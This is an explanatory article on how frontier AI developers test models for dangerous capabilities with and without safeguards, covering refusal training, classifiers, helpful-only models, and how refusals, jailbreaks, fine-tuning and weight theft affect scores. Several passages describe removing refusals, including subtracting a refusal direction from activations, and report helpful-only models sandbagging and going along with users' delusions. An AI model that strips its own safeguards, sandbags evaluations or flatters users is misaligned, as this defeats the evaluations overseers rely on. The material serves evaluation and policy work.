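# Reporting dangerous capability results with and without safeguards in frontier AI model reports

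## Two ways of testing the same model

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, test those models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A developer can run a test with the safeguards working, so that the model may decline a question or a filter may block the answer. This gives a post-mitigation result ("mitigation" is another word for a safeguard). The developer can also remove the safeguards first and let the model answer as well as it can, which gives a pre-mitigation result. The two results can differ greatly, and developers differ in which they publish.

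### Model reports and their readers

A model report is the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and risks, usually on the day of release. Companies also call it a model card, system card or safety card. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as "a detailed report" of its work to understand and reduce the model's risks. Dangerous capability results are only part of a model report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes tests of how the model treats users under 18, how well it resists malicious instructions planted in outside content, and whether it stays within the scope of its task.

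Governments and outside researchers are the readers who matter most for safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for writing model reports, argues that these readers need the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. Test results also help them forecast what later models will do and prepare defences in time. They need this evidence most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the developer often cannot undo the release.

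Several developers give selected bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, more details of their tests than they publish, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Everyone else depends on the model report, and McCaslin and colleagues complain that reports often omit basic details of method.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation measures

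A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. These evaluations usually concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI research that runs without human help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, covers all of these.

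These tests differ from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, because it may obediently help a malicious user. Musheno counts an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. The model should be compared with the tools the user already has.

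Developers test for dangerous capabilities in several ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with standard scoring. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for weaknesses. An uplift study compares how far one group of volunteers gets with the model and how far another gets without it. These methods can give quite different impressions of the same danger. Musheno cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the laboratory work itself.

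Much of a benchmark's content looks harmless. Developers ask experts which skill an attacker would most likely lack, then test the model for that skill in an innocent setting. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. For biological weapons, OpenAI considers practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment failed, to be one of the main bottlenecks for a novice. It therefore tests whether its models can troubleshoot ordinary experiments.

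ProtocolQA, a test set from the research organisation FutureHouse, is one source of such questions. *LABBench2* (2026), a later benchmark in the same line, describes how experts write them. They take a laboratory protocol, introduce an error that would clearly ruin the result, describe the ruined result, and ask for the mistake. For example, a protocol for growing a common gut bacterium might call for overnight incubation at 37 °C. The question writer changes the temperature to 60 °C, reports that nothing grew, and asks the model to name the single error that explains it.

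OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model must compose an answer instead of picking one from a list. It also gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 54%, as a warning threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored about 41%, and its score stayed below that threshold after OpenAI corrected for questions the model had refused.

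Developers use a score like this to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or security. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, covers a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. No single benchmark determines the decision. Astra fell short on the ProtocolQA questions but passed the warning line on three other laboratory tests, and OpenAI treats it as High.

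### The layers of safeguards

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The large developers combine several of them, and the Astra card describes one such combination in detail.

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI trained Astra not to produce biological, chemical or cybersecurity content that the company's policies forbid. The training included practice resisting jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a safeguarded model to answer requests it should refuse. On a set of biology requests that OpenAI classes as severe, Astra's replies scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can also refuse without saying no, by replying politely and leaving out the substance, which matters later when someone has to mark the answer.

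Classifiers are separate programs that screen the model's inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. OpenAI runs two in sequence. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines where the answer falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. If this classifier detects a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until another check has determined whether it is safe.

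Monitoring and account controls work over a longer span than filters that check one answer at a time. Such filters may miss a harmful project if a patient user breaks it into steps that each look acceptable and spreads them across several sessions or accounts. OpenAI sends accounts that cross set risk levels for deeper review, sometimes by a person. It can then tighten the blocking on an account, restrict what it can access, or ban it.

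Account controls can also loosen the safeguards. OpenAI lets vetted laboratories and security professionals apply for "trusted access", which permits work that the ordinary product blocks. On a test of writing proof-of-concept exploits (programs that show a software flaw is usable), Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under the setting for approved defenders. The model kept most of its original ability under both settings, but the standard safeguards restricted who could use it.

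Refusal training changes the model's weights, so any copy of the weights includes it. Classifiers, monitoring and account controls run on the developer's systems, and someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them. Developers therefore also guard the weights against theft with access controls, network restrictions and insider-threat programmes. This security mainly keeps the other safeguards from being bypassed, rather than blocking individual harmful answers.

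Developers can also filter harmful material out of the training data before any of these measures apply. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) lists such filtering among OpenAI's mitigations. Unlike refusal training, which affects what information a model will provide, this filtering affects what information it learns.

### Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results

A pre-mitigation result measures what the model can do. A post-mitigation result measures what a user of the protected product can get from it.

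*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the strictest definitions. It defines a pre-mitigation model as one that has no safety measures and refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation model as one that has undergone safety training or sits behind filters. The post-mitigation model is typically the version the public uses through a chat service.

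The prefix "pre" is somewhat misleading. It suggests a version of the model from before the developer added safeguards. But a developer may train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same stage, so sometimes no such version exists. Bowen and colleagues note that the developer must then build a helpful-only model for the test, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. In the o1 card, OpenAI describes its pre-mitigation versions as differing from the released model in their later training, so the filtering of the original training data presumably applied to both.

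"Post-mitigation" is an even looser term, since a developer can switch safeguards on one at a time. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra with refusal training in place but without the classifiers that protect the product. Those scores reflect neither the model's full ability nor the product as customers would encounter it. Under trusted access, two customers of the same product may also have different safeguards. Readers can learn little from a post-mitigation score unless they know which safeguards were on and for which users.

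*Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, calls a test before safeguards are applied a "maximal capability evaluation" and a test afterwards a "safeguard evaluation". Developers use the first to learn how dangerous the model could be and what protection it needs. They use the second to decide whether the protected model is fit for release, and they repeat it when they change the safeguards, retrain the model or give it a new tool.

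The two tests have different aims, so they use different methods. To measure a model's maximum capability, testers may use anything that improves its performance, including further training, carefully written prompts and additional software around the model. This is called elicitation. Safeguard evaluations rely mainly on prompts, because that is how most users interact with the model.

Both kinds of result tend to be too low. Better elicitation might have revealed more capabilities in the model without safeguards, and an undiscovered jailbreak might reveal more in the model with them. OpenAI acknowledged the problem of incomplete elicitation in the o1 card and again in the Astra card, where it describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do.

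### Where the terms came from

The vocabulary goes back to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on December 18, 2023. The policy tracks catastrophic risks in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. In each area, OpenAI committed to running the same evaluations on two versions of a model and recording a risk level for each on a scorecard, from low to critical.

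To measure pre-mitigation risk, OpenAI planned to test the "worst known case" by giving base models highly tuned prompts and training special versions for the particular misuse in question, with no mitigations in place. To measure post-mitigation risk, it planned to test the model after adding safety measures, again looking for the worst case it knew of. In the company's sample scorecard, which used invented entries, persuasion was rated medium before mitigations and low after them.

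Pre-mitigation risk was to guide how heavily OpenAI secured the model and which safeguards it developed. Post-mitigation risk, the risk that remained once those safeguards were in place, determined whether OpenAI could release the model. Tying security to pre-mitigation risk makes sense because someone who steals a model may get it without its safeguards.

In the framework, the two terms described levels of risk, which a committee assigned after weighing many tests. A year later, OpenAI was also using them for models and individual scores. The o1 card, from December 2024, labels research versions without the released model's safety training "o1 (Pre-Mitigation)" and reports some of their results beside those of the released model.

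The difference between the pre- and post-mitigation versions of o1 varied by test. On ProtocolQA, the two performed about equally, 6 and 8 percentage points above the older GPT-4o. On long questions about biological threats, experts preferred the pre-mitigation model's answers to human experts' answers for accuracy 75% of the time. OpenAI gave no combined figure for the post-mitigation model on these questions because the model consistently refused some of them. Harmless questions about failed experiments, like those in ProtocolQA, are unlikely to trigger the safeguards, so the results differ mainly when the questions themselves look dangerous.

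OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) renamed the scorecard as a Capabilities Report, on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and added a separate Safeguards Report, on whether the protections are strong enough. The Astra card uses the term "helpful-only" for the version without refusals. Outside researchers still use the older pair of terms, and the distinction behind them has lasted longer than the scorecard.

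### The questions in dispute

The main dispute is whether developers should report results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues hold that they should, and found in early 2025 that companies rarely tested both versions. Reporting could mean publishing a figure, publishing only whether the model crossed a threshold, or giving the details only to a government. McCaslin and colleagues, who want fuller reporting, accept that some details of these tests could help a malicious user.

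Whether developers must report both is a separate question, for legislators and regulators, and a voluntary practice can change with the next release.

Either result is hard to interpret without the other. A low score from a model with safeguards may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but refused the task. A high score from a model without safeguards shows that the ability exists, but not how much of it an ordinary user, a determined jailbreaker or someone who stole the model could access.

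## How a model is tested without its safeguards, and what refusals do to a score

To get a pre-mitigation result, a developer needs a version of the model that will attempt every question. Developers have four main ways to get one. They can test a copy from before safety training, train a helpful-only model for the purpose, make a version that refuses less often, or take the release model and switch off the classifiers around it. These methods leave different safeguards in place, so two results labelled "pre-mitigation" may not be comparable.

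### Ways of removing the safeguards

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from partway through training. The earliest useful checkpoint is the base model, which has been trained only to predict text. It has had no refusal training, but it is bad at following instructions and using tools, so a low score may only mean that it failed to follow the task's instructions. Later checkpoints are more skilled but may already refuse.

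Some developers also hope to save time by testing a checkpoint from shortly before release, then using automatic measurements to confirm that the model has changed little since. The Frontier Model Forum considers these techniques unreliable so far, so developers make cautious estimates of how much ability the model might gain between checkpoints.

Training a helpful-only model takes more work. OpenAI researchers have described two methods. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the one used for GPT-4o. The researchers removed safety-related questions and refusals from the example conversations used in later training. They then trained the model to answer every query, using a reward model (a second model that scores answers).

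The other method starts with a model that has already learned to refuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) applied it to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, and its refusals of such prompts fell to nearly 0%. With mild tuning of the training settings, the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This method starts from almost the same weights as the released model, so the two versions are easier to compare.

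Researchers can also suppress refusals without further training. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, located this direction in two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the activations for prompts that the model refused and subtracted the average for prompts that it answered. If r is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and h is an activation, the edited activation is

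h − (r · h) r

This removes the component of h along the refusal direction. After the edit, the models chose essentially the same answers to multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the direction represented the tendency to refuse rather than the knowledge needed to answer.

"Low-refusal" is a looser category, which the Frontier Model Forum uses for model versions that developers keep only for testing, with fewer safety restrictions and sometimes extra training in the dangerous skill. The name implies that some refusals remain. Anthropic tested its Claude 3 and 3.5 models using such a version, and Bowen and colleagues object that the company did not state how often it refused. So readers cannot tell how much those refusals lowered the score.

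The simplest method is to switch off the classifiers, because this doesn't change the model's weights. Anthropic released one model in two configurations that differ in roughly this way. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

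Lifting these outer safeguards does not produce a helpful-only model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, a later version, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The company still used a separate helpful-only version for its test of automated influence campaigns.

### Why a true "before" version may not exist

If a developer trains a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same stage, no earlier version with the final skills but without the refusals is available to test. Each update changes the same weights for both purposes, so stopping early would give a model that is less skilled and also refuses less.

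Newer safety training may make the two even harder to separate. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes "safe-completions", a method the company used for all the GPT-5 models. It teaches a model to give as much of an answer as is safe, instead of just choosing whether to answer. Such training affects how the model writes its answers as well as which questions it declines.

A base model may tend to refuse even before any safety training. When researchers trained several open-weight base models to follow instructions, with only harmless mathematics as training data, some of them often refused harmful requests. They probably learned to refuse from their original training text, which may well include conversations with other chatbots.

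A helpful-only model also keeps any effects of data filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. The two models performed similarly on biology tests, so the reduction seems to have had little effect in this case. A more thorough filter could leave a larger gap between a helpful-only model and one with no safeguards at all.

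### How refusals lower a score

Suppose a test has n questions and counts every refusal as a wrong answer. For question i, let rᵢ be the chance that the model refuses and pᵢ the chance that it is correct if it answers. The expected score is the average

score = (1/n) × Σ (1 − rᵢ) × pᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the questions. Take a model that would get 80% of the questions right, and that refuses 60% of the time whatever the question. Its score is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. A model that answered everything and got 32% right would have the same score, though it would be far less capable.

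Tests with written answers can work in the same way. StrongREJECT is a widely used method for marking replies to harmful requests. Its formula, which *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sets out, is

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it complied, and the two quality marks run from 0 to 1. A refusal makes the score zero, however good the answer might have been.

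Counting refusals as wrong answers makes sense in ordinary benchmarks. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, does this so that every model is scored on the same number of questions and cannot raise its apparent accuracy by skipping the hard ones. The rule is cautious there because it gives no credit for knowledge the model has not shown. But in a dangerous capability test a low score is reassuring, so the same rule can make a model look safer than it is.

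The effect of refusals on a score also depends on the number of attempts. OpenAI gave o1 twelve attempts at each of its hacking challenges (*o1 system card*, 2024). A model that refused a random 60% of attempts would refuse all twelve only about 0.2% of the time, so refusals would lower its score much less than in a single-attempt test. When Wallace and colleagues tested other companies' models on long biological threat questions, they discarded refusals and tried again, and also used jailbreaks. Repetition does not help if the model always refuses a question. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 on that test because it refused to answer.

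The format of a question can also change the refusal rate. Epifantsev and colleagues tested models on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, asking each question with and without its answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they usually refused in open form, mainly because they were told to reply with a letter. A safeguarded model's multiple-choice score may therefore be close to its pre-mitigation score, while an open-ended test of the same knowledge gives a much lower score.

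Some safeguards pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 Mythos 5.1 biology access* quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5's biology safeguards send flagged requests to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. If a test includes these replies, the score on each flagged question reflects Opus 5's ability. The overall result then mixes the abilities of two models, and the usual correction for refusals does not apply.

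### Why dividing by the answered share can fail

The usual correction is to divide the score by the share of questions that the model answered. In the example above, dividing 32% by 40% gives the true figure of 80%, because the model refused easy and hard questions equally often.

Now take a made-up test of 100 questions in which the model refuses half.

| Questions | Number | Would get right if it answered all | Got right in the test |
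|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Answered | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 25 |

The reported score is 25%. Dividing it by the share of questions the model answered gives 50%, which is its accuracy on those questions. Its true ability is 70%. The correction recovers only 25 of the 45 missing points because the model would have been more accurate on the questions it refused.

In general, the corrected score equals

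true score − cov(r, p) / (1 − average refusal rate)

The covariance, cov(r, p), is positive if the model tends to refuse questions it would get right, negative if it tends to refuse questions it would get wrong, and zero if it has neither tendency. In the table it is 0.10, and dividing by 0.5 gives the missing 20 percentage points.

The corrected score can also be too high. If the model would have got only 5 of the refused questions right, its true score would be 30%, but the corrected score would still be 50%. A reader can't tell from the 50 answers which case applies. Without further evidence, the reader knows only that the true score lies between 25%, if the model would have got every refused question wrong, and 75%, if it would have got every one right.

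The direction of the error depends on why the model refuses. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) examines models that decline factual questions when they are uncertain. The more closely their refusals match the questions they can't answer, the more accurate they are on the rest, so scoring only the questions they answer overstates what they know. Safety refusals depend on how dangerous a question looks, and a dangerous-looking question may be easy or hard.

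Epifantsev and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence on this point. They sorted the WMDP questions by how often each model refused the open version, then compared the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice versions. Accuracy was roughly the same in all the groups, with no statistically significant link between refusing a question and answering it correctly. In several subject areas, the models did as well or better on the questions they mostly refused. The correction would therefore have been about right for these two models and this kind of knowledge. But both models are far smaller than frontier models, and picking an answer from a list is much easier than writing a working protocol, so a developer cannot assume the same result in its own test.

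Partial answers can also distort the corrected score. Suppose the model in the first example refuses 60 of 100 questions, but half of these refusals are polite replies that leave out the substance. A grader may record those 30 as wrong answers and only the other 30 as refusals. The model then appears to have answered 70% of the questions, so its corrected score is 32% divided by 70%, or about 46%, even though its true accuracy is 80%.

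Correcting scores for refusals can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that refusals and safe completions can make scores underestimate ability. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests that a few of Astra's large gains on biology tests may come mainly from the way OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Two models with the same abilities can get different corrected scores if they refuse at different rates or refuse different kinds of question. The surest remedy is to test a version that answers the refused questions.

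### Errors that remain without the safeguards

One problem with testing a model without its safeguards is that it may still refuse some requests. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 models for cybersecurity risks and reported several results "without guardrail mitigations". These guardrails were separate programs such as Llama Guard 3, which screens requests and replies, so the models still had their own safety training. They tended to refuse the more severe requests, such as help with gaining higher privileges on a computer, and complied more often with requests to scout a network.

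Bowen and colleagues criticise the phrase "without guardrails" because it suggests a model without restrictions. Refusals did not invalidate the test in question, because it measured whether Llama 3 would agree to help with an attack. But a reader may take the phrase to mean that the test measured the model's full ability. Meta did use a helpful-only version for its phishing test, so that the effects of safety training would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. For its hacking tests, it describes the model as "unmoderated", which leaves open whether the model could still refuse.

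Models that developers call helpful-only can still refuse requests. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined some of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT's test set and often expressed regret after complying with others.

Removing refusals may also damage a model's skills. Bowen and colleagues' definition provides a check: on uncontroversial tasks, where neither version refuses, the pre-mitigation model should do at least as well as the released one. The pre-mitigation version of OpenAI's o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, failed this check on a task that involved finding a published virus genome in a public archive and reporting the start of it. Over ten attempts, its success rate was 0%, compared with 100% for the safeguarded version. OpenAI gives no explanation, but the two versions had different later training, which may have affected how well they used the tools.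 Ten attempts at one task are weak evidence about the models' general skill, but they show that a pre-mitigation score can be the lower of the two for reasons unrelated to safety.

Evidence is mixed on how a lack of safety training changes a model's behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time in one evaluation. These answers were confined to a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Further training on incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as it did the version with safety training. Reinforcement learning gave a different result in OpenAI's *Emergent misalignment*. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for false information or insecure code made it misaligned in other areas too, and the effect was strongest in a helpful-only version.

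Several other helpful-only models, including Anthropic's helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5, tend to go along with users' delusions, a habit that could affect a capability score more directly. A model that agrees too readily might also accept a faulty laboratory protocol when the test is to find the fault. Researchers have reduced many of the side effects by training models on a written description of a consistent helpful-only character, rather than only rewarding compliance, but the models still agreed too readily.

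A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In one test, researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems and a goal, and let them find a document suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 gave deliberately poor answers much more often than the ordinary version, which often recognised the situation as a test and rejected it. The helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Removing refusals can therefore make a model more likely to sandbag. This does not show that Anthropic's published scores are too low, because a normal capability test assigns no such goal.

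Developers look for sandbagging by searching transcripts of their tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a Claude model search a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations for sandbagging or refusals. The sample covered two partly trained versions, the final model, and a helpful-only version. This method cannot rule out sandbagging that a model never mentions in its visible reasoning. *Claude Opus 4.6 system card part 2 frontier alignment* reports that Anthropic thought such hidden sandbagging unlikely, but the commentary doubts that developers can count on this for long and expects the method to fail when the stakes are highest.

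### Weak elicitation and the lower bound

Even a cooperative model may score badly if the testers do not know how to get the best from it. METR, an independent evaluator, first tested o1 with a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model act step by step and use tools, and found that it did worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the scaffold so that o1 chose among six options at each step, o1 overtook the best public model and performed comparably to people given two hours for each task. METR still thought that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, because o1 often misused its tools. METR also lacked information about the tool formats that OpenAI had used in training.

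The gains can be much larger. Wan and colleagues cite Google's Naptime project, which built a scaffold for finding software flaws and improved results on an earlier version of Meta's benchmark by up to 20 times. Meta's own tests of the same skill had used a single plain prompt, so Llama 3's low scores were poor evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

Further training can also raise a score. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals, then trained it on biology questions and web searching. Its results improved on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more skilled. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Taking its most common answer over repeated attempts did not help. A low score is more convincing when several serious methods have stopped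 producing gains than when the testers have tried only one.

Testers cannot try everything, so they must decide how much effort is enough. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what likely attackers could manage with their money and skills. A faulty tool that anyone could repair should not count as a limit on the model's ability. A weakness that remains after experts have tried to overcome it is more likely to be a real limit.

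Unequal effort can also distort the comparison between the two results. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, the company manually adjusted the settings and tools of the pre-mitigation model, in the version without web access, to improve its score on hacking challenges. It did not do the same for the other models. Any difference between the two scores would then reflect both the safeguards and the better elicitation.

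Developers treat a pre-mitigation result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because a model that fails a task under the test conditions might succeed under others. OpenAI says o1 might have shown more capability with, for example, additional prompting or training, longer runs, or people working with it for weeks or months. Users also keep finding better techniques after a model is released. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a safety margin below a capability threshold, or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

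A score can still be too high if the model found a shortcut. With web access, OpenAI's deep research model solved 29.6% of professional-level hacking challenges on a single attempt. In some attempts it found hints or complete solutions online, and the figure fell to 17.7% once OpenAI excluded those attempts. A score is a lower bound on the model's own skill only if the testers have removed such shortcuts.

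## What jailbreaks, fine-tuning and stolen weights leave of the safeguards

A pre-mitigation score estimates what a model can do without safeguards, but most attackers start with a protected model, through either the hosted product or a fine-tuning service that trains a private version for a customer. A few might steal the weights, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Bowen and colleagues argue that a post-mitigation result gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause. How far the harm could exceed that bound depends on which safeguards the attacker still faces.

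| Attacker | Classifiers, monitoring and bans | Refusal training | Knowledge left out of the training data | What the attacker can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who jailbreaks the hosted product | Still running, though a jailbreak may get past them | Present, but a successful jailbreak gets round it | Still missing | Something between the post- and pre-mitigation results |
| Customer with a fine-tuning service | Still running, if the developer applies them to customised models | Fine-tuning may weaken or remove it | Mostly missing, though the customer's data may restore some | Close to the pre-mitigation result if the outer safeguards are weak |
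| Thief or insider with the weights | None | Present in the released version but removable; absent from a helpful-only copy | Still missing; restoring it takes data and training | About the pre-mitigation result: less with poor hardware, more with further training |
| Anyone with an open-weight model | None that the user cannot switch off | Present but removable | Still missing; restoring it takes data and training | As for a thief |

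### Jailbreaking the hosted product

A jailbreaker has to get past every safeguard on the product, including the refusal training and the classifiers, and keep doing so without losing their account. The difficulty varies enormously between products.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated the cost of finding a working attack on four leading models. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit where Bowen and colleagues work, ran several hundred thousand automated prompts under identical conditions. It looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning reusable attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6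 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

These prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert help raised the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold. FAR.AI also did not try every known attack, so the two stronger models may have weaknesses it missed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, instead measures the working time its experts need to jailbreak a model. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), two models released six months apart differed fortyfold in the expert effort required. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI researcher Xander Davies says the time rose from about 10 minutes to about 7 hours for some models over six months. Protection varied by topic, with jailbreaks taking around 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other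 harmful content.

AISI nevertheless found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work are a real obstacle to a casual attacker, but a developer can't assume an attack will keep requiring that much work once someone has automated the search.

More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. According to Davies, scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort and money each company has put into its defences. A reader therefore can't infer one developer's post-mitigation result from another's, even when their models have similar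 abilities.

A jailbreak that works may still yield less than the pre-mitigation score. Suppose that p is the share of questions the model would get right without safeguards, j is the share of requests that the jailbreak gets the model to answer, and q is the share of the model's normal accuracy that remains in those answers. The attacker's expected score is then

j × q × p

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 80% before mitigations. A jailbreak gets it to answer 75% of requests, and the answers keep 90% of their normal accuracy. The attacker's score is then 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 54%. A reported score of 5% from testing the safeguarded model with plain requests would badly understate the danger, while the pre-mitigation score would overstate it, though by less. The calculation assumes that the jailbreak works equally well on questions the model would get right and those it would get wrong.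 Repeated attempts can raise the share of requests answered, but each failure gives the monitoring another chance to catch the attacker.

Of the three numbers, q is the least certain. A jailbreak can make a request longer or stranger than the questions a model normally handles, which may make the answer worse. FAR.AI's prices and AISI's working times measure how hard an attack is to find, so they don't measure this loss of quality.

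Wallace and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how jailbreaks affect answer quality. They jailbroke three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. On the long questions about biological threats, these models scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that the researchers had retrained for biology, so the jailbroken answers evidently had some value. But the researchers had no helpful-only versions of the three models for comparison, so the result does not show how much the jailbreaks reduced quality. A direct test would put the same questions, with known answers, to a jailbroken product and its helpful-only version.

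When bypassing safeguards makes a model's answers worse, the loss of quality probably protects people more in biology than in cybersecurity. A novice may be unable to spot a subtle error in a laboratory protocol and could waste weeks on it. Someone who asks for an attack program can run it immediately and ask the model for corrections.

Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as an approximate upper limit on what a jailbreaker could obtain. This is reasonable, since a jailbroken model is unlikely to do better than one that cooperates fully. But the limit applies only to attackers who use the model no more skilfully than the testers did.

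Attackers can also switch products, so strong safeguards on one model offer little protection if another model has the same dangerous skill and costs $58 to break. FAR.AI therefore argues that the whole market's security depends heavily on its weakest frontier model. A developer's post-mitigation result cannot reflect this because it covers only that developer's product.

### Fine-tuning through the developer's own service

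In a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies examples and the developer trains a private version of the model on them. The developer keeps the weights and can screen the examples before training, run classifiers on the finished model and close the account of a customer who misuses it. Refusal training is the safeguard most at risk, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that refusal training changed.

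Bowen and colleagues report that fine-tuning services usually moderate the training data but that several research teams got past the moderation. When Bowen's team reviewed the industry in early 2025, Google's Vertex AI platform let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro without restrictions on the data. Bowen's team considered it trivial to remove the models' safeguards under those conditions. They advise developers whose models have dangerous capabilities to build highly reliable safeguards before offering fine-tuning.

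Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested small research models protected by circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Further training on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats, quickly made the protection ineffective. A company that customises a model for its own paperwork could likewise weaken the model's safeguards.

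A post-mitigation result for the ordinary chat product is therefore weak evidence about a customised model. The relevant test would use a fine-tuned version with the remaining classifiers and monitoring switched on. If these work well, the customer may get little more dangerous capability than an ordinary user does. If the developer relies mainly on refusal training, the customer may get nearly all the capability measured in the pre-mitigation result. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, so a customer with good data might exceed that result.

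### Theft by outsiders and insiders

Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account controls. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 methods a thief might use, including phishing, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against other kinds of targets.

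RAND defines five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

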